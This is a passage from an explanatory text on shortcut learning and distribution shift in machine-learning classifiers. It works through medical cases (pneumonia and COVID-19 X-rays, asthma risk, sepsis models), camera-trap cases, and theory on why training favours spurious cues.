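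Both faults could be fixed in the underlying model. Blurring the input restored nearly all of the detector's performance. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text brought accuracy on the pictures with logos back to 85.0%, without lowering accuracy on the original pictures.

Kauffmann and colleagues present their results as the first demonstration of the Clever Hans effect in unsupervised learning. For anomaly detection, at least, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) came earlier. It found the effect in every model it examined, though not in every decision those models made.

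### The legend of the tank detector

People often explain shortcuts with a story about tanks that is probably untrue. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network passed a test on photographs held out from training, but did no better than chance on a new batch. It had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the pictures without them on sunny days.

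*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects many versions of the tank story, which contradict one another on almost every point. The events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and sometimes the photos with tanks are the sunny ones. The earliest printed version in the essay is from a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus. As the blog post *Detecting Tanks* points out, the article calls the story a "legend" and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year without the word "legend".

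The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email included in the LessWrong forum discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin replied that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. He does not mention in the email whether anyone tested this explanation.

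In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. The essay suggests that the talk Fredkin heard was theirs, which is a reasonable guess. If so, Fredkin's objection was probably mistaken, because a 1962 report from the project describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a rebuttal.

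Another popular example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers gave it this flaw on purpose, to see whether people would spot it when shown explanations of the classifier's answers, so accounts that present the flaw as accidental are wrong.

The essay argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, since real classifiers seldom become useless on new data. Kauffmann and colleagues measured losses of about four to eight points for trucks and fish, which fit that view better than the drop to chance performance in the tank story. But an average can hide a much larger failure on some kinds of input, as it did with the GitHub X-rays.

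### What makes a correlation spurious

A copyright tag is clearly a spurious cue for recognizing a horse, but in less obvious cases a developer needs to know what "spurious" means. Researchers use the word in at least three ways: for a correlation that is not causal, for one that is unstable, and for one that is merely unwanted.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show why this definition is poorly suited to prediction. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Moonlight does not cause the tides, so the correlation between the two is spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

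Machine-learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 of them, or 4%, relied on causation. The most common criterion, used in 44% of the papers, was whether the correlation generalises to unseen data. Other criteria were whether it was relevant to the task (36%), whether it was harmful (28%) and whether a human would use it (18%). Some papers used more than one criterion.

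Bell and Wang find problems with all four. Relevance depends on the intended task. An ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" shows an angler holding up a fish, and the angler counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has no category for anglers. Human-likeness is an odd standard for systems that people hope will outperform them, such as those for medical diagnosis. Whether a correlation is harmful depends on which harms one considers. Researchers seldom say across which distributions a correlation must hold for it to count as generalising, and no correlation holds across all of them. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a relation between the data and the researcher's expectations, and that the technical-sounding word obscures this.

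Bell and Wang are right about how researchers use "spurious" in practice, and Geirhos and colleagues partly agree, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". But that doesn't make the label entirely subjective. If a spurious correlation is one that is unstable across the settings where the model is meant to work, the developer's expectations affect the choice of settings, but anyone can then measure whether the correlation holds in them. In the cow and camel example, the background rule scores 50% on random backgrounds regardless of what the developer hoped for. The vagueness Bell and Wang found is a good reason to demand that researchers name the target distribution, but a weaker reason to abandon the definition.

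On this definition, a background can be good evidence. Researchers who use the Waterbirds dataset to test for shortcuts treat the scenery as irrelevant to whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, but a birdwatcher would consider it relevant. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, according to Geirhos and colleagues, though they cope much better than models when those surroundings are missing.

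Suppose a farm keeps cows on grass and camels on sand, and will continue to. The two cues from the earlier example agree in 81.5% of its photographs, and when they agree, their shared answer is correct 99% of the time. The farm could accept those answers automatically and have a person check the remaining photographs. If it refused on principle to use the background, it would have only a shape detector that is wrong 15% of the time.

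Some stable correlations are still unwanted. Online abuse is disproportionately aimed at minority groups, so comments that mention these groups are more likely to be abusive, and Bell and Wang expect this to hold beyond the training data. A moderation model that uses the correlation will also flag harmless comments in which people say they are gay. Testing the model on comments from another website may not reveal the problem, because the correlation probably holds there too. The developer has to compare how often the model flags harmless comments that mention these groups with how often it flags other harmless comments.

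## Kinds of distribution shift, with cases from medicine and biology

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training distribution P and the distribution Q of the data people use it on. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes, because the remedies differ. If the only change in a new town is that a disease is more common, a simple calculation can correct the model's predictions, but if doctors there define the disease differently, the developer needs new labels.

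### What can change

Write x for an input, such as an X-ray, and y for its label, such as "pneumonia". A distribution over labelled examples assigns a probability p(x, y) to every pair, which can be split up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the other factorization, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs with that label.

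In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. If an ecologist moves a camera from a forest to a desert, the backgrounds change, but a picture of a coyote is still a picture of a coyote. In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. During a flu epidemic more people have flu, while the symptoms of flu stay the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input should get a different label. This happens when a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease. (The names vary. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on learning theory, uses "posterior drift" for a change in the labelling.)

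The shares of subgroups in a population may also change while each subgroup itself stays the same. In the earlier example, cows on grass and camels on sand each made up 47.5% of the images, while cows on sand and camels on grass each made up 2.5%. When backgrounds are random, each group makes up 25%. The background rule is always right on the two common groups and always wrong on the two rare ones, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

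Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. It is 0% for the background rule and 85% for the shape rule, whatever share of the data each group makes up. A tester who knew the groups could therefore have used the original test set to find the fault, without any images from Q.

These definitions overlap. Label shift normally changes p(y | x) too. For example, a cough is more likely to be caused by flu during an epidemic. Label shift is also a subgroup shift in which the subgroups are the labels. Each kind of shift is best understood by what it assumes stays fixed, though in real cases often nothing stays fixed.

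### Prevalence and predictive value

Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Its positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct. Suppose the test is given to 1,000 people in a hospital ward where 30% have the disease, and to 1,000 people in a town where 1% do.

| | Ward, 30% ill | Town, 1% ill |
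|---|---|---|
| Ill people who test positive | 270 of 300 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 70 of 700 | 99 of 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 270/340 ≈ 79% | 9/108 ≈ 8% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The out-of-distribution gap is zero, yet a positive result that would probably be right in the ward is probably wrong in the town. Calling everyone in the town healthy would be right 99% of the time, so accuracy is a poor guide here.

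Pure label shift is easy to correct if the new prevalence is known. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds rise from 30:70 to 270:70 in the ward and from 1:99 to 9:99 in the town. A developer can replace the ward's starting odds with the town's without retraining the model. This works only if ill people in the town look like ill people in the ward, which is doubtful if the ward admits only severe cases.

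Most medical studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Prevalence does not affect the AUC, because each comparison is between one ill patient and one healthy patient, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. A real fall in AUC therefore means that something besides prevalence has changed. Positive results can still become less trustworthy while the AUC stays steady.

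### A bound on the error under Q

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do after a shift. It applies to yes-or-no classification and to every rule in a set H, the set from which the training method picks its rule:

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The developer can estimate the error under P with an ordinary held-out test.

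The divergence d(P, Q) measures how different the inputs are, as far as the rules in H are concerned. Take two rules from H and find how often they disagree with each other on inputs from P, and then on inputs from Q. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. Nobody needs labels to see whether two rules disagree, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. In practice, researchers approximate it by training another classifier to tell inputs from P apart from inputs from Q. If that classifier does badly, the divergence is probably small. (With finite samples the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

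The last term, λ, is the error under P plus the error under Q of the single rule in H for which that sum is smallest. Call this rule h*. The proof compares the trained rule h with it in three steps:

1. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree at most ½ d(P, Q) more often under Q than under P.
3. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

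Adding up these errors gives the bound.

In the cow and camel example, the bound is close to the actual error for one rule and uninformative for the other. Let H contain only the background rule and the shape rule, and let Q have reversed backgrounds. The two rules disagree on 18.5% of images from P and 81.5% of images from Q, so half the divergence is 63 points. The shape rule has the smaller total error, 15 + 15 = 30 points. The bound on the background rule's error is then 5 + 63 + 30 = 98%, close to its actual error of 95%. For the shape rule, the bound is 15 + 63 + 30 = 108%, which guarantees nothing, although the actual error is only 15%.

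The divergence and λ are the same for every rule in H, so the bound is always lowest for the rule with the lowest error under P, which in this example is the shortcut. A developer can use the bound to judge whether a shift might be dangerous, but not to identify which rule will stay accurate after it.

Developers also cannot check λ without labels from Q, because one of the two error rates it combines is the error rate under Q. Suppose Q contained the same images as P but with every label reversed. The divergence would be zero, so comparing the unlabelled images would reveal no problem. Yet each rule's two error rates would add up to 100%, making λ equal to 1. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, when λ is large, no rule does well on both distributions, and training on P cannot be expected to produce a rule that works on Q. Developers usually assume that λ is small because the task seems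 to be the same in both places. That assumption is safe for cows, but less so for some of the medical cases below.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 112,120 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, and tested each on new scans from its own source and from elsewhere.

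| Training scans | AUC, same source | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Performance was significantly worse in three of the five comparisons with other hospitals. In the other two, which tested single-source models in Indiana, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. But Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop there.

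Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of scans at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the cases at each hospital, the Mount Sinai model had a positive predictive value of 48% on Mount Sinai scans and 1.4% on NIH scans. The change in prevalence alone would have cut it to about 2%, so label shift explains nearly all of that drop, but it can't explain the fall in AUC from 0.802 to 0.717.

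The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. The combined AUC can be higher than both because it includes pairs in which a patient with pneumonia comes from one hospital and a patient without it comes from the other. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the scans with pneumonia but only 20% of those without, so a model can rank most of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When the researchers ranked the scans by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

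A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. The metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. The researchers divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of these were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

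To test directly whether the pneumonia models used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall rate of pneumonia fixed at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model had an AUC of 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Across the five sets, the higher a model scored on new patients from the two hospitals, the lower it scored in Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, because the sets differed only in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease.

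The comparison between the original hospitals is much harder to interpret because they differed in several ways at once. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to be moved, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai scans counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. The prevalence of pneumonia also differed, and the researchers could not say how much of the loss was due to each difference.

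A model can have this problem even if it is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a neural network correctly identified whether portable scans came from the emergency department or the wards in all 6,254 test scans. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the make of scanner to help predict pneumonia, but this might stop working if the hospital replaced its equipment.

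### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

In 2020 several groups built COVID-19 detectors by combining scans of infected patients from one source with scans of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach with 408 positive scans from a GitHub collection and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. For comparison, they made a second dataset with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative scans, all from the Valencia region of Spain and published by the same research team. They expected this dataset to contain fewer shortcuts.

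DeGrave and colleagues report that both models had an AUC above 0.99 on new scans from their own sources, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on scans from the other dataset. The AUCs of simpler models fell by as much.

Concept shift was a plausible explanation. Many of the GitHub scans came from figures in scientific publications, which tend to show visible signs of disease. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia scans, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The loss persisted, so the difference in labels was not the main cause. (Fainter signs of disease could still have made the Valencia scans harder, and relabelling does not measure that.)

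Edits to the scans supported the shortcut explanation. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between two scans, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. A marker should not affect the diagnosis at all, though the size of this increase may not be typical because it comes from a single pair of scans.

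Even the external scores may overstate how well these models work. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative scans, and the difference was similar enough that a model could exploit it in either, so the external test would not reveal this shortcut. Zech and colleagues describe a related problem with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model may learn to detect drains instead. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, testing at another hospital would not reveal the problem, but the model would fail on patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

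How people collect the data seems to matter, despite the result from Valencia. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 datasets for two cues, image sharpness and contrast. Both cues predicted the label in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but neither did in the three datasets that medical professionals curated. One of those three came from the Valencia project, so a dataset can be free of these two cues and still contain others.

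Later detectors also lost accuracy over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) reports that one model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent test set. By then many patients had been vaccinated, and the researchers also examined changes in age, sex and disease severity. Because so many things changed together, the shift doesn't fit a single category.

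### Asthma and intensive care

A model can be dangerous even when it is used on exactly the same kinds of patients it was trained on. In the 1990s, a US project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including a dangerous one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

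Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent them home, where their risk of death would have been much higher.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same false pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks too, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also have received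 extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a newer kind of model that learns a separate curve for each fact about the patient and some terms for pairs of facts, then adds them all up. Its test AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the other methods they compared. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, and apparently that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do as well. The researchers suspect that these patients were also treated earlier or more aggressively.

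Using the model would cause a concept shift. The patients' records, x, would stay the same, but the probability of death given those records would change because the treatment had changed. A held-out test can't detect this, since the test patients with asthma also went to intensive care. In the Ben-David bound, the divergence is zero and all of the risk comes from λ, which a hospital could estimate only by sending patients with asthma home and counting the deaths.

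Whether the model is wrong depends on its purpose. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the same model is good for a health insurer. The insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthma does predict a lower risk of death under that care.

### Animals at new camera sites

Ecologists photograph wildlife with camera traps, which are triggered by heat or movement. These cameras make it possible to study a change of background while much else stays the same. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot.

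In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites and tested it at those sites and at nine new ones. At the known sites, they mostly trained on images from even days and tested on those from odd days. Splitting at a single date would have introduced seasonal differences in vegetation and animals between the training and test images.

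The classifier was right on 80.9% of the images from known sites and 59.0% of those from new ones, a gap of 22 points. When the researchers cropped the images to the animal, accuracy was 91.9% at known sites and 80.4% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, so much of the loss apparently came from the surroundings. Even with cropping, the error rate was more than twice as high at new sites, which could be due to differences in lighting and camera type, or to the background left inside the crop.

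This case is closer to pure covariate shift than the medical ones. The sites were in the same region and had the same species, and the overall mix of animals was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably explains little. But the mix varied from site to site, so a classifier could learn to associate certain backgrounds with certain species.

More pictures from the same places hardly helped. Training on all the images from each training site instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier needed about 20 times as many training examples of a species to do as well at new sites as at known ones.

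The researchers also trained detectors, which only had to draw a box around any animal in the picture. On single images, their mean average precision was about 77% at known sites and 71% at new ones. When a detector could use the whole burst of up to five frames, it scored about 85% at both. The features that separate an animal from its background evidently carry over to new sites better than those that distinguish a bobcat from a cat.

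Building on this difference, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* using one general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier for each new region on a small set of local labels. Local labels are necessary when a region has species missing from the training data, because a classifier can't correctly name an animal it has no category for.

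Large datasets have not removed the problem. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that biologists put far too much trust in benchmark scores. In one of their examples, a network trained on more than three million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States was about 97% accurate on data like its training data, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region. They recommend that researchers publish their test images, state where they expect a model to work, and link to online tools that let readers try the model on their own labelled images.

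The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for a "crisis" is thin. The article is an opinion piece with no new data, and 36% is the worst result for one model. A handful of failures is enough to prove that a high score can mislead, but not to estimate how often it does. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further, suggesting that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained settings. One reason to doubt this is that the animal detectors did equally well at new sites when they could use several frames.

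*Machine-learning in optimization of CRISPR technology* (2026) reviews models that help scientists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Almost all of them performed inconsistently on new types of cell, but models specialised for one type did well on that type. For models that predict how tumours respond to drugs, *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (2026) recommends splitting the data so that the test set resembles what the model will face in practice.

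### Clinical models at new hospitals

In medicine, external validation means testing a finished model on data from outside the setting where its developers built it. Such tests are uncommon in some fields. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found that 21 used external data, while 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test data of any kind. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that 27 of 75 studies of models for intensive care patients with sepsis reported an external validation.

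*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), another review, describes worse performance in a new setting as an expected consequence of distribution shift. A hospital that hasn't tested its model yet can reasonably assume this, but the size of the drop varies enormously and is sometimes negligible.

Models can also keep their ranking at new hospitals, even if their scores change. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, compared several starting points for training chest X-ray classifiers, using 816,183 scans from seven datasets. For adult patients and images of 512 × 512 pixels, the best was DINOv3, a network that Meta had trained on a huge collection of unlabelled web images. It was also the best on scans from other institutions, so a developer who had chosen it based on in-distribution tests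 would have made a good choice.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined the independent tests for each of two models from Epic, a US company that sells medical records software. The model for predicting which patients will have to return to hospital had an AUC of 0.73 at the company's own test site and 0.70 across five outside studies. The AUC fell further for the model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC was 0.65 across three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays in total.

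The sepsis model's results vary widely around the average of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital at the top of that range could have concluded from its own experience that the model's critics were wrong.

An average over all patients can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) describes a network for detecting pancreatic cancer with AUCs of 0.997 and 0.999 on two test sets in Taiwan and still 0.920 in the United States. But its sensitivity for tumours smaller than 2 cm fell from 92.1% to 63.1%, so it missed more than a third of these small tumours.

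Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, whereas each hospital trains the second on its own patients. This removes much of the shift between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92.

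Even so, performance varied considerably between institutions, the positive predictive value was low, and staff had to handle a great many alerts. Most inpatients do not have sepsis, so a model with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms, just as the 90% test did in the town. Local training also doesn't resolve differences in how sepsis is defined. Epic's second version is trained on one international definition, and a hospital that counts its cases by another will get a different score from the same patients and predictions.

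## Why training favours shortcuts

In the cow and camel example, the background predicted the label more accurately than shape did (95% against 85%), so using it improved accuracy on the training data. Classifiers also rely on shortcuts when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and they could score just as well without the shortcut. Many rules then fit the training data equally well, and training tends to produce particular ones.

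### Two perfect features

Suppose the label is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and a classifier receives two numbers for each image. The core feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The spurious feature is +3 for cows and −3 for camels. Both have the same sign as the label in every training example. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive.

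Countless pairs of weights get every example right, including pairs that ignore the spurious feature. One way to choose is to require a score of at least 1 in the correct direction for every example, then take the smallest weights that achieve it:

minimise a² + b², subject to a + 3b ≥ 1

The solution has weights a = 0.1 on the core feature and b = 0.3 on the spurious one, so the sum of squares is 0.1. Using the core feature alone would require a weight of 1, and the sum of squares would then be 1, ten times as large.

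Every training example now scores 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 in the correct direction, and so does every held-out example from the same distribution. If the spurious feature flips, the score becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and accuracy falls from 100% to 0% even though the core feature is intact in every image.

Small weights matter because they correspond to a wide margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The margin is about 3.2 for the weights 0.1 and 0.3, and only 1 for the rule that uses the core feature alone. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent, a common training method that repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, finds the widest margin even when the margin isn't part of the training objective. The theorem covers linear classifiers,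 data that a linear rule can classify perfectly, and standard measures of error such as the logistic loss. That loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but their ratio approaches that of the largest-margin rule. An example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect them.

In the two-feature case, every example changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so if both weights start at zero, they have that ratio from the first step.

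The outcome depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If it is ±B instead of ±3, the score after a flip is (1 − B²)/(1 + B²), which is negative whenever B is greater than 1. A background that fills most of a photograph plausibly has a larger scale, in this sense, than the outline of a cow.

### When a few examples break the pattern

Adding a single cow on sand to the training data would fix this classifier. That image has features +1 and −3, so the weights must also satisfy a − 3b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights become a = 1 and b = 0. Real datasets usually contain some such exceptions, yet classifiers trained on them still rely on the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two reasons this happens even in tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear rule can use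 it.

One reason is geometric. Real cows differ from one another, and a largest-margin classifier needs larger weights the more examples it has to fit, probably because bigger collections include more hard cases. Fitting every example by shape therefore takes large weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by relying on the background for most examples and using shape only for the few exceptions. One experiment tested this by training a largest-margin classifier to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with one extra number representing background colour. The colour matched the label between half the time and always in training, and was always reversed in testing. Accuracy was lower the more reliable the colour had been in training.

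The other reason is that gradient descent is slow. In the cow and camel example, the background matches the label in 95% of images. The largest-margin rule ignores the background, but the first training step moves the weights towards the average example, which is 1 for shape and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 for the background. After that step, the classifier gets every image with a mismatched background wrong. Later steps correct this, but the background's influence relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

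Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this second effect by making two copies of each picture, one with a matching cue and one with a mismatched cue, then duplicating the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

A model can rely on a cue that has no visible correlation with the label. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When every test image was greenish, a network's score fell by roughly 20 points or more. The researchers traced this to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

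### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can learn bent boundaries, but in practice they often learn straight ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly using that feature. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, while two classes that alternate in five bands require four.

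Researchers trained networks on examples made up of 50 numbers: one simple feature and 49 five-band features, any of which was enough to classify an example. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which removed the information it carried. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the others. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the five-band features.

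In one image experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful clue.

In another test, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data, even after an extensive search over training settings. The shortcut lowered in-distribution accuracy too, but a developer who doesn't know that 100% is possible might be satisfied with 95%.

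These results do not fit the margin explanation. Combining all 50 features would give the widest margin, but the networks achieved less than half of that margin. Soudry and colleagues' proof for linear classifiers evidently doesn't extend to neural networks in any simple way.

Researchers are less certain how far simplicity bias explains failures on natural photographs, because nobody can list the features of a photograph and count their straight pieces. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their own findings extend to other data. A network can also compute a feature without using it in its answers,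 which matters for some of the remedies.

### Larger models and small groups

A larger network is usually more accurate on average, but it can be less accurate on the groups in which the cue misleads. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They weighted the examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally in training.

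The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. In networks wide enough to fit every training example, it fell below 40%, while average accuracy rose. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% for the best small model and at most 57.6% for those that fitted the training data perfectly. (Without the weighting, it was poor at every size, so a small model is no protection in itself.)

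Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A large model can get every training example right by learning a rule and memorising the exceptions, and training favours the rule with the fewest exceptions. In the cows and camels example, classifying by background gets 5% of the images wrong, compared with 15% for shape, so training favours background. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so it needs a rule that also works for the heavily weighted minority.

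Simulations supported this account. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, or removed the information from the spurious feature, larger models did better rather than worse than smaller ones on the worst group.

The account also explains why the weighting failed. The largest-margin boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so counting an example ten times does not move it, although deleting examples can. When the researchers discarded majority examples until all groups were the same size, they kept 3.4% of the CelebA data, yet a large network reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. These networks were small by current standards, and Sagawa and colleagues cite other shifts under which larger models are more robust, so the result is specific to datasets with a strong cue and few exceptions to it.

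### A few frequencies are enough

Some shortcuts are hard to see in an image. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies, with broad areas of light and dark in the low frequencies and fine detail in the high ones. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for categories that a network recognises from a handful of frequencies. They removed one frequency at a time from a category's images, measured how much the network's error rose, and kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most.

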